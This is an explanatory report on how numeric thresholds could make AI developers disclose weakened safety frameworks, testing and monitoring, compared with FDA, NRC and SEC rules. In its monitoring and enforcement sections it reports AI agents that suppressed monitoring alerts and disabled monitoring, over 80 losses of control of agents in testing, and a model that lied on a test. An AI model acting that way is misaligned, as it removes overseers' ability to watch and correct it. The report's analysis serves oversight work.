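Anthropic revised its policy four more times in the 134 days after it released version 3.0. The policy's changelog dates these versions to 2 April, 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026.

Anthropic made what it called "two minor updates" to the policy in version 3.1, on 2 April. On the same day it changed the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safety work. It replaced the goal of launching ambitious research projects with more detailed goals for running them, because it had already started them. It had also finished an internal report on how different rules for keeping data could improve its safeguards.

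Anthropic had met the goals it removed, so there is no reason to think the removal weakened anything. But a count of deleted commitments would not have distinguished achieved goals from abandoned ones, and a count limited to the policy itself would have left out the new goals.

Version 3.2, on 29 April, gave more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help oversee the company. The Trust can now request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. These changes strengthen outside scrutiny and could fit into a few sentences. A count of numbers would not have included the briefing requirement, because "regularly" isn't a number, but a count of commitments would have risen. SB 53's wording would cover this change as readily as a weakening of the same size, because a "material" change can either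 strengthen or weaken a framework.

Anthropic announced both revisions in dated entries on a public page. Versions 3.1 and 3.2 are only 27 days apart, as are 3.2 and 3.3, which shows a weakness in the 30-day rule. A developer that revised its framework this often and took the full 30 days to publish each change could replace a version before the public saw it, though the law would still require it to publish and justify each material modification.

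A moving baseline would suit frameworks as well as models. If a company had to compare each version with the last one it justified in public, it could not make a large change through a series of minor ones. The comparison would be easy because each version is a fixed document that anyone can save.

### Numbers inside a framework

Numeric disclosure thresholds are easiest to apply to the parts of a framework that are themselves numbers. If a new version cuts the required testing period from six weeks to two, readers will agree on what changed and usually on which version is stricter. They can compare the figures without knowing the company's intentions or reading the rest of the document.

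A percentage threshold for such changes can still treat the same change differently depending on how the company writes the figure. Suppose a framework allows a filter to miss 0.1% of dangerous requests, and the company raises the limit to 0.2%, an increase of 100%. If the framework had instead required the filter to catch 99.9% of those requests, the same change would lower the figure to 99.8%, a fall of about 0.1%. A 10% threshold would require disclosure in the first case but not the second. A rule that made any loosening of a listed number material would require it in both.

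Such a rule would give developers a reason to avoid numbers. A company that promised "thorough" testing would have nothing to report when it cut testing from six weeks to two, while a competitor that had promised six weeks would have to report the same cut. The EU Code limits this problem by requiring risk tiers that are "measurable" and trigger points for lighter tests. Companies can define these trigger points by time or training compute. California requires companies to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities but does not explicitly require those thresholds to be numeric.

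The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require numbers in safety frameworks. Regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks have the same 180-day deadline and could require a standard table of figures. The table might list the shortest testing period before a release, the longest interval between full assessments, the test scores that trigger extra safeguards, and the number of outside evaluators. Companies could choose their own values, but they would have to fill in every row, and deleting a value would count as a change.

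The table would also have to record what each figure measures. If a model counts as dangerous when it scores above 50% on a test, a company could switch to a harder test and keep the 50% threshold, so fewer models would exceed it. Listing the test's name and version beside the score would make the switch visible. Similarly, a company could shorten a testing period without changing its stated length by counting from when it books the testers instead of when they first get access to the model.

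## Measuring changes in safety practice and checking the reports

A developer can do less safety work without editing its framework. The company in the invented case cut its tests for biological-weapons risk from six weeks to two, and its framework needed no edit because it promised only "thorough" testing. A percentage threshold could require the company to disclose the cut if the law specified what to measure and someone outside the company could check the figure.

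### Testing time

The company cut its testing time from six weeks (30 business days) to two weeks (10 business days), a 67% reduction. A rule that required notice of any reduction above 25% would cover this. The company holds the testing records, such as the date testers first got access to the model and the logs of their tests.

Florida has accused OpenAI of rushing its tests of GPT-4o, which the company released in May 2024. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI moved the launch forward to the day before a Google release and spent one week on an evaluation that needed months. It also alleges that Altman, the chief executive, overruled safety staff who asked for more time. Even if the allegations are true, a change threshold might not have required OpenAI to disclose the short evaluation. The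 threshold would compare that week with the time OpenAI spent testing an earlier model, not with the time GPT-4o needed. If OpenAI had also tested the earlier model for a week, it would have had no change to report.

A company can shorten its testing without making it worse. If it buys more computers, it can run the same automated tests in less time, and 15 testers can do as much work in 10 days as five can in 30. Testing can also get worse while its length stays the same, if the company assigns fewer people or tests a different version from the one it releases.

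Google faced a complaint of this last kind in February 2026, when it updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on a watchdog group called the Midas Project, that Google first pointed to its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro and later said it had also run further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate report, and the group suspects the update had been running on that newer model. A rule on testing time would therefore have to count only the days when testers had the version customers would get.

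The time given to outside evaluators is easier to check because they have their own records of when their access began and ended. Kodama and Chen note that the EU Code of Practice recommends at least 20 business days before release. If the company in the invented case gave outside evaluators access throughout its testing, the cut would reduce their time from 30 days to 10, half the recommended minimum.

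The Code also recommends access to more than the finished product where the risk assessment calls for it. Evaluators may need the model's written reasoning or a version with most of its safeguards removed. A developer could withdraw that version without changing the reported figure of 20 days. Evaluators might then spend much of their time on requests that the model refuses, and so learn less about what it can do.

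### Monitoring coverage

Developers use monitors, which are often AI models themselves, to look for dangerous behaviour by other AI systems during training and internal use. A law could require notice when the monitored share falls by more than a set percentage, but whether a drop crosses that threshold would depend on the unit used to measure the share. If a developer does 1,000 training runs in a quarter and monitors all but the ten largest, which use 60% of its training compute, it monitors 99% of runs but only 40% of compute.

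Only the developer has most of this data. Monitoring coverage could fall harmlessly if the developer stopped monitoring small models that can't run programs or reach the internet. Coverage could also stay at 100% while the monitoring stopped working. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that AI agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A record that a monitor was on when a run began would not show whether an agent later disabled it or suppressed its alerts.

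A better measure would include how much the monitors catch. A developer could plant 200 examples of forbidden behaviour each quarter and count the alerts. If the monitors caught 180 in one quarter and 120 in the next, the detection rate would have fallen from 90% to 60%, regardless of coverage. The developer would have to keep the examples about equally hard to detect, since it could otherwise raise the rate by planting easier ones.

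### Shares of compute and staff

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, spread over four years. This amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's compute later grew tenfold, it could keep its promise with 2% of the new total. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said on leaving in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and OpenAI disbanded it that month. Outsiders could not tell how much of the 20% the team had received, because OpenAI did not publish how it divided its compute.

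The share of compute used for safety can also fall while safety work increases. If a company doubles its total compute and increases its safety compute by half, the safety share falls by a quarter, for example from 4% to 3%. A rule could require notice only when both the share and the absolute amount fall.

The company's payroll shows how many people work in each department. Hiring 1,000 salespeople would lower the share of staff in safety without taking anyone off safety work. The company could also keep that share steady while moving its safety staff onto product work, such as making a chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, so an auditor would have to ask employees what they work on.

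### A proposal to publish compute shares

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) proposes a way for companies to account for all their compute. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, but a government could use their disclosure design without imposing a slowdown.

Each company would log every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time it took and the person or account responsible. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs into categories, and the company would estimate how much of its hardware was idle. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

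| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Answering requests through apps and other services | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds training | Requests and answers that the company later trains on | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | Experiments, training, and internal AI use that supports them | 64% |
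| Non-capabilities research and development | Research that does little to make models more capable | 4% |
| Idle | Spare hardware, downtime and new equipment not yet in use | 7% |

Research that makes models both safer and more capable counts as capabilities research, so the 4% for non-capabilities research is a poor measure of safety research. For example, if a company expanded a project that made its models better at following instructions, which can improve both safety and usefulness, the capabilities share would rise.

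The company would publish the shares every two weeks or so, with its method, its estimated error rate and any discrepancies that its auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a fraction p of the compute in that category really belonged to capabilities research, the chance of at least one such project appearing in the sample would be about:

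1 − (1 − p)^30

This is 96% if a tenth of the compute is in the wrong category, but 45% if a fiftieth is. A reader would still have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

Dean and Larsen argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. They do not claim this accuracy for the basic design. If the 6% refers to a company's total compute, it is larger than the 4% share for non-capabilities research. The disclosure could then reliably show capabilities research falling from 66% to 20%, as in their example of a slowdown (the 66% includes customer use that feeds training), but not a company halving its non-capabilities research.

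Two-week figures would also be a bad basis for a change threshold, because every large training run would reduce the other shares while it lasted. An average over several months would produce fewer false alarms.

The authors suggest that companies first make the disclosure part of their safety frameworks under SB 53, since California can fine a large developer for breaking its framework. They also suggest later moving it to documents that carry heavier liability, such as financial reports.

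### Who can check a reported number

Nearly all these figures come from the developer's own records. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's compute threshold and the revoked US executive order both relied on self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

Cloud providers keep their own records of chip use because they bill customers for it. If a developer reported 10 million chip-hours and its providers had billed it for 12 million, a regulator would know to ask about the difference. But one provider's bills don't cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere, and they don't show whether a chip-hour went to safety research. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such software against developers who disguise their work. Meters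 built into the chips would take up to four years to develop and another four to become widespread.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026) recommend letting auditors see records of compute allocation and interview staff. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice and depends heavily on information from the company. An auditor could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend new reviews after major changes.

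California requires no audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, with the delay meant to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

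The FRONTIER Act, as the US House of Representatives received it, would require every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework and explain any material deviations. Very large developers would also need a verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would assess whether the company's practices were adequate as well as whether it followed them. It would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time.

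In the invented case, the auditor might accept two weeks of testing as "thorough" because the framework sets no minimum. The verifier could report that two weeks was too short for the risk, even though the developer had broken no promise. The verifier would also have to disclose any material limit on its access, so the developer could not secretly withhold the testing logs.

An employee may know about a cut before any auditor arrives. Kodama and Chen explain that SB 53 protects Californian staff who assess or manage risk if they report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk to the attorney general or federal authorities. Other state law protects any California employee who reports a suspected breach of a statute. According to the California State Assembly, late amendments removed contractors from SB 53's protections, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*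 (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that they left too few people eligible. The protections also depend on what the employee reasonably believes. A tester who thought two weeks was unwise, but neither illegal nor dangerous enough to risk a catastrophe, might have no protection. If developers had to report cuts above a numeric threshold, the tester could recognise a violation more easily.

### Penalties for a missed notice

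| Law | Maximum fine | Who can seek or impose it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Illinois's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | $1 million per violation per day | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |

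The penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports under SB 53, but the state cannot fine them under this clause if they don't. Amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Gallagher considers this a weak deterrent for a company such as OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion.

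*Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Illinois sets a higher fine for repeated violations. In the EU, the maximum fine under Article 101 of the AI Act rises with a developer's annual turnover and would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. But the 20 business days for evaluators are a recommendation in a voluntary code, so a developer that allowed only 15 would not automatically face a fine. The Commission would have to find a breach of the Act itself, such as an inadequate evaluation.

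The FRONTIER Act sets a lower penalty of $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates a frontier model without a current registration.

### Complaints and enforcement

The Midas Project made an early public complaint under SB 53 in February 2026, after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated the model as its first with "High" cybersecurity capability and wrote in its report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, that this activated the associated safeguards. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework also required protections against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

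OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged having no definitive test for such independence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

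A number in the framework would not necessarily have settled the dispute, because people can agree that a score exceeds a limit and still disagree about which models the limit covers. In 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and that the company argued the limit did not apply to a coding model.

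In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of omitting risk tiers from its model reports, which readers could easily check. In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May to comply with SB 53, OpenAI had promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its separate Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control, one of the four categories. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law.

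By early December 2026, California had not announced a case under SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, but the suit claims unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus court orders and any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI said the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

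The complaint also cites OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of AI agents in testing, which IBTimes UK reports as more than 80. The attorney general's office says it still does not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

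## How drug, nuclear and securities rules define a significant change

Drug manufacturers, nuclear plant operators and listed companies have long had to decide whether a change or an error is large enough to report. Their US regulators all use percentages but give them different weight. The drug regulator sorts many changes by percentage, the nuclear regulator uses a percentage to interpret a general phrase, and the securities regulator accepts a percentage only as a first check.

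### Percentage limits on a drug's ingredients

Besides the active drug, a tablet contains inactive ingredients, or excipients. Fillers add bulk, binders hold the tablet together, and lubricants stop it sticking to the press. A manufacturer may want to adjust these after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the product. FDA's *Immediate Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (1995), part of a series known as SUPAC (scale-up and postapproval changes), recommends how to test and report such changes. FDA staff slides by Zhang (2024) still use its levels of change.

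A Level 1 change is unlikely to have any detectable effect on the product's quality or performance. A Level 2 change could have a significant effect, and a Level 3 change is likely to. For excipients, the FDA turns these descriptions into percentages of the tablet's total weight. The limits apply to increases and decreases alike:

| Excipient | Level 1, up to | Level 2, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Filler | 5% | 10% |
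| Starch, to help the tablet break up | 3% | 6% |
| Binder | 0.5% | 1% |
| Magnesium stearate, a lubricant | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Talc, to help the powder flow | 1% | 2% |
| Other ingredients that help the powder flow | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| All excipient changes added together | 5% | 10% |

The last row is a rule for adding up changes. If a manufacturer adds 2.5% of one filler and removes 2.5% of another, the FDA counts a 5% change, not zero.

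A drug manufacturer can report a change to the FDA in three ways. It can describe a minor change in its next annual report. For some larger changes, it sends a notice called a "changes being effected" supplement and can go ahead before the FDA finishes its review, although the FDA may later reject the change. For other larger changes, it needs approval first.

| Change | Annual report | Notice | Prior approval |
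|---|---|---|---|
| Excipients | Level 1 | None | Levels 2 and 3 |
| Batch size | Up to 10 times the test batch | More than 10 times | None |
| Factory | Within one facility | Adjacent buildings or another campus | None |
| Equipment | Same design and operating principle | None | Different design and principle |
| Mixing times and machine speeds | Within the validated range | Outside that range | None |

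Suppose an approved tablet weighs 400 mg, of which 4 mg (1%) is magnesium stearate. The tablets stick to the press, so the manufacturer raises the stearate to 5 mg and removes 1 mg of filler. Stearate is now 1.25% of the tablet. The increase of 0.25 percentage points is exactly the Level 1 limit, and the two changes total 0.5%, below the combined limit of 5%. The manufacturer reports the change in its annual report, along with long-term stability data for one batch.

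A year later the manufacturer raises the stearate again, to 6 mg. This adds only another 0.25 points, but the FDA measures from the approved recipe, so the increase counts as 0.5 points. That is a Level 2 change, and the manufacturer needs approval. At 7 mg the change would be Level 3, and the manufacturer would normally have to give both versions to volunteers and compare the amounts of drug in their blood. For a drug such as warfarin, where the gap between a useful and a harmful dose is narrow, 6 mg would already be Level 3.

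The FDA could set separate limits because excipients affect a tablet in ways that a laboratory can measure. Too much magnesium stearate, for example, can slow the rate at which a tablet dissolves. Technicians can dissolve the old and new tablets side by side and compare them with a similarity score:

similarity = 50 × log10(100 ÷ √(1 + average squared difference))

The score is based on the difference between the percentages of drug that have dissolved from the two versions of the tablet at each time point. If they differ by 5 percentage points throughout, the score is about 65. If they differ by 10, it is just under 50, and a score of at least 50 suggests that the tablets are similar.

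The FDA also had research to work from, including manufacturing experiments at the University of Maryland under an FDA contract and studies of drug absorption at the universities of Michigan and Uppsala. The manufacturing process was also stable, because the tenfold batch limit applies only if the recipe, procedures and type of equipment stay the same. Manufacturers that make several changes at once should consult the FDA instead of relying on the levels.

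Not every threshold came from research. For slow-release drugs, the FDA's 1996 draft guidance allowed a combined Level 1 change of 2% in the ingredients that control release. The final version allowed 5%, according to Citeline's *SUPAC-MR final guidance increases allowable Level 1 content variation*.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

Manufacturers may need to adjust AI software in a medical device repeatedly, whereas a tablet's recipe can stay the same for decades. The FDA therefore lets device manufacturers include a "predetermined change control plan" in their original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined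 Change Control Plan*, dates from 18 August 2025, according to the National Law Review.

Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, lists the three parts of such a plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans, and wants to retrain it every quarter on scans from more hospitals. Its plan could describe the retraining, the scans it will use to test each version, and the minimum share of strokes each version must detect. The company could then release any version that passed. Adding tumour detection would fall outside the plan, so the FDA's usual rules for changes would apply.

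The number in this plan measures how well the software works, not how much the company has retrained it. The FDA doesn't need a general limit on retraining because it can judge the test and the pass mark for one product with one purpose.

### "More than a minimal increase" at a nuclear plant

An applicant for a US reactor licence must give the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a safety analysis report. It describes the plant, its procedures and the accidents that the plant must withstand. The rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, which dates from 1962, determines when an operator can depart from that description without permission. According to eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, from the online edition of federal regulations, an operator needs a licence amendment to change the plant's technical specifications. It also needs one for any change that would:

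- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report covers
- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- cause more than a minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a different type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result
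- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the methods of evaluation that the report uses

If none of these applies, the operator can make the change but must record its reasons in writing and send the NRC a summary of all such changes at least every 24 months. The NRC therefore learns of minor changes too, and can question an operator that has misjudged one.

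Until 1999 an operator needed approval if a change "may" increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) explains that a strict reading of this wording had burdened the industry with no clear benefit to safety. The NRC replaced it with "more than a minimal increase". For frequency and likelihood it left "minimal" to the operator's judgement, but for radiation doses it gave a formula:

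largest minimal increase = 10% × (regulatory limit − current calculated dose)

For some accidents the dose must also stay within a lower guideline that the NRC uses when it reviews licence applications. The NRC worked through several examples, with doses in rem, a unit of radiation exposure:

| Accident and person exposed | Limit | Dose before | Dose after | Largest minimal increase | Approval needed? |
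|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel handling, thyroid dose at the site boundary | 300 | 50 | 70 | 25 | No |
| Fuel handling, thyroid dose at the site boundary | 300 | 25 | 65 | 27.5 | Yes |
| Loss of coolant, whole-body dose in the control room | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The plant in the second row ends with a lower dose than the plant in the first, but it needs approval because its dose increases more. In the third row, half a rem is too much because the control room dose is already close to its limit.

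An operator could still approach the limit in steps. The NRC compares each change with the plant as it now stands, including earlier changes, so the baseline moves. If an operator used the full 10% each time and no lower guideline applied, the remaining margin after n changes would be:

original margin × 0.9^n

Seven changes would use up just over half the margin, and 22 would use up 90%. Graham Wallis, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, raised this problem five months before the final rule. Wallis pointed out that engineers had created the margins because their predictions were uncertain, and knew of no argument that the uncertainty had fallen.

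The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wrote in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999) that the 10% figure "lacks sufficient justification". Some members thought the lower guidelines gave enough protection, and some thought the concern was exaggerated. But NRC staff and the industry both supported the figure, and the NRC kept it.

A formula was possible for doses because the law already limited them and operators already calculated them for the accidents in their reports. The NRC also knew roughly how large the error in these calculations was, and treated differences of about 0.1 rem as too small to review. The last item on the list of eight guards against operators lowering their calculated dose by changing the method of calculation.

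The nuclear industry proposed treating an increase of up to 10% in the calculated frequency of an accident as minimal, but the 1999 rule kept a qualitative standard. The NRC also declined at that time to let operators rely on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of serious accidents from the failure rates of a plant's parts.

On 1 July 2026, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposed letting an operator show that an increase in risk is minimal by calculating how the change would affect the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core and of a large early release of radioactive material. The NRC would already have to have accepted the operator's risk model for another purpose, and the change would have to preserve safety margins and backup protections. The NRC bases this proposal on the decades it and the industry have spent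 developing such models. It hoped to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

### The 5% rule of thumb in company accounts

Securities law deals more with errors in a company's reports than with changes to its products, but the word "material" causes the same difficulty there. By the 1990s many companies and auditors assumed that an error of less than 5% did not matter. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained that some companies deliberately recorded errors within such a limit, according to FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*.

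The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) treats an error in a company's accounts as material if it is substantially likely to matter to a reasonable person. The SEC's staff accept a 5% threshold as a first step, which can support a preliminary assumption that a smaller error is unlikely to matter, but they say that relying on it alone has no basis in law or in the accounting literature. In the bulletin's example, the staff disagree with a company's managers and auditor, who conclude that a 4% overstatement of net income is immaterial because it is below 5%.

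The staff list considerations that may make a small error material:

- whether the item can be measured precisely or is an estimate, and how imprecise the estimate is
- whether the error masks a change in earnings or another trend
- whether it hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations
- whether it turns a loss into a profit, or the reverse
- whether it concerns a part of the business that the company has described as important
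- whether it affects compliance with regulations
- whether it affects compliance with loan terms or other contracts
- whether it increases managers' pay, for example by triggering a bonus
- whether it conceals an unlawful transaction

Suppose a company earned $100 million and reported $104 million, when analysts had expected $102 million. The error is only 4%, but it hides the company's failure to meet analysts' expectations. If managers' bonuses depended on earning $103 million, that would be a second reason to treat the error as material.

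The company must consider each error separately and then all together. It can't offset a material overstatement of revenue with an equal overstatement of expenses, even though its profit would be correct. Small errors can also accumulate. If a company overvalues its inventory by a further $2 million each year, the total error after four years is $8 million. The staff add that investors would probably care if managers had deliberately misstated earnings by just less than a threshold. This kind of avoidance also occurs in other fields.

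A 5% screen is workable because companies report the same items in the same unit every quarter, and auditors check them. But the figure came from habit, not from a measurement of harm to investors. The bulletin cites one study suggesting that many auditors used 5% to 10% of net income, and another finding little uniformity in their judgements. The US accounting standards body had rejected general numeric rules because it thought no formula could include everything an experienced person would weigh.

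Companies can also use judgement to avoid correcting errors. In *Assessing Materiality*, Munter (2022), then the SEC's acting chief accountant, wrote that companies often reversed the bulletin's argument and claimed that a large error was immaterial for qualitative reasons. A company that dismissed small errors for falling below 5% and large ones on qualitative grounds would rarely have to correct anything.

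### Which of these conditions AI development meets

AI training is much less stable than tablet manufacturing. A developer may change its data, algorithms and hardware between models, so 5% more training compute this year can have a different effect from 5% last year. The FDA's levels work best when a manufacturer changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. The FDA asks manufacturers that make several changes at once to contact it, and AI developers are usually closer to that case.

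Quantity is less closely tied to harm in AI training than in these other fields. Training with 1% of the original compute can remove a model's refusals, while much longer training on Portuguese text may add no danger. The FDA handled a similar problem by making the limit on changes to some ingredients 50 times stricter than the limit for fillers. An AI regulator could set separate limits for training on hacking, biology or ordinary text, but it would need measurements of what each kind of training does.

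Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are closer to a radiation dose, because they measure something nearer to the harm. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it scores 50% on such a test, and the current version scores 20%. Under a formula like the NRC's, a minimal increase would be at most 10% of the remaining 30 points, or 3 points. But if the test has 100 independent questions, chance gives the score a standard error of about 4 points. The regulator would need a much longer test, and evidence that a higher score means more danger outside the laboratory.

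Safety practices meet more of the conditions for a percentage threshold than training does. Outside evaluators can count their days of access in the same way for every model, and a developer can keep the same release procedure for a year. A percentage could therefore serve, like the SEC's 5%, as a first check that leads to further questions. It could not show that a 20% cut in testing is harmless, because developers have not established how many dangerous behaviours they miss for each week of testing they cut.

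AI regulators also have far less experience. The nuclear rule was 37 years old when the NRC introduced its 10% formula, whereas the first compute threshold for AI dates from 2023. Some of the missing data would be fairly quick to collect. A regulator could fund an AI equivalent of the FDA's Maryland experiments. Researchers would retrain copies of one model with 0.1%, 1% and 5% more compute on different subjects, then test each copy for dangerous abilities. The results would need regular updates as training methods changed.

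All three older systems also have a detailed baseline that someone outside the company has examined. The FDA approves a drug's recipe, the NRC reviews a safety analysis report and auditors check the accounts. The invented company promised "thorough" testing, which gives no figure to compare with its two weeks. California also doesn't receive a routine list of the changes that a developer considered too small to report, while the FDA receives one every year and the NRC at least every two years.

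For technology without a long record, the FDA and the NRC have moved towards approving a process instead of setting a general numeric threshold. The NRC's July proposal would let operators adopt new safety calculation methods without a separate review if the NRC had approved their programme for testing those methods. The NRC expects this to help new reactor designs in particular, because they lack existing plants' decades of operating data. An AI developer could similarly agree with a regulator on the retraining it plans, the tests it will run after each round and the results that would require a notice. California and the EU already require developers to write down much of this in their safety frameworks, but neither requires a regulator to approve the framework before the developer relies on it.

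## Staying just below a threshold

A developer that plans a model slightly above a compute threshold can avoid the duties attached to the threshold by training a slightly smaller model. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of complying and on how much the developer loses by using less compute.

### When a smaller training run pays

Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute is worth b dollars to a developer, and each operation costs p dollars. The developer's profit from a run of C operations is:

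b × log10(C) − p × C

Each extra operation adds less value than the one before but costs the same, so the developer prefers to stop when the next operation would cost more than it adds. At that size, the developer spends b ÷ ln 10 on compute, about 43% of b (ln is the natural logarithm).

Now suppose a law adds a fixed cost F to any run above a threshold. Let r be the developer's preferred compute divided by the threshold. If the developer cuts the run back to the threshold, it loses (b ÷ ln 10) × ln r in benefits and saves (b ÷ ln 10) × (1 − 1/r) on compute. It cuts back if the difference is less than F:

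(b ÷ ln 10) × (ln r − 1 + 1/r) < F

If b is $1 billion and the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer that prefers 1.1 × 10^26 would lose $41.4 million in benefits by cutting back but save $39.5 million on compute, for a net loss of $1.9 million. For a developer that prefers 2 × 10^26, the net loss would be about $84 million.

| Cost of the duty (F) | Preferred runs that developers cut back | Largest cut in compute |
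|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | Up to about 5% above the threshold | 5% |
| $5 million | Up to about 17% above | 14% |
| $20 million | Up to about 38% above | 27% |
| $100 million | Up to about 2.15 times the threshold | 53% |

A light duty to send a notice therefore distorts training much less than a heavy duty, but it still has some effect because small cuts cost little. If F falls tenfold, from $5 million to $500,000, the affected range shrinks only from 17% to 5%.

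F includes the cost of writing a report and any losses from revealing something useful to rivals or having to wait. If a law delayed by two weeks the release of a product that earns $2 billion a year, it would postpone about $77 million in sales. A duty to get approval can therefore cost a developer far more than a duty to give notice, even if the paperwork is the same.

These results assume that the developer knows exactly how much compute it will use, considers one run at a time, and gains nothing from being above the threshold, although some customers might trust a regulated developer more. They also assume that a tenfold increase in compute is worth the same amount, b, at every scale. The results depend on the price of compute as well. With b at $1 billion, the developer spends $434 million on its preferred run, but 10^26 operations cost only about $140 million at the $2 per chip-hour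 used earlier. If $140 million is the full price, a developer near the threshold must have a smaller b, and so loses less by cutting back. The affected ranges then extend to about 28% above the threshold for F = $5 million and to 2.4 times the threshold for F = $100 million.

The model also assumes that less compute always means a weaker product, but a developer can often recover some of the lost capability by moving work into activities that the law counts differently or not at all.

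F can differ between two developers under the same law. In California, a company that has already trained a frontier model avoids only the duties attached to its next model if it keeps that model below the threshold. A company that has never crossed the threshold avoids all the duties by staying below it, so it has a stronger reason to do so.

### Companies near other legal thresholds

Economists test for this behaviour by looking for bunching. They count the companies just below a threshold and compare the number with what they would expect without the rule. They can use the size of the excess to estimate how far companies moved, and then use that to estimate how much the companies would pay to avoid the rule.

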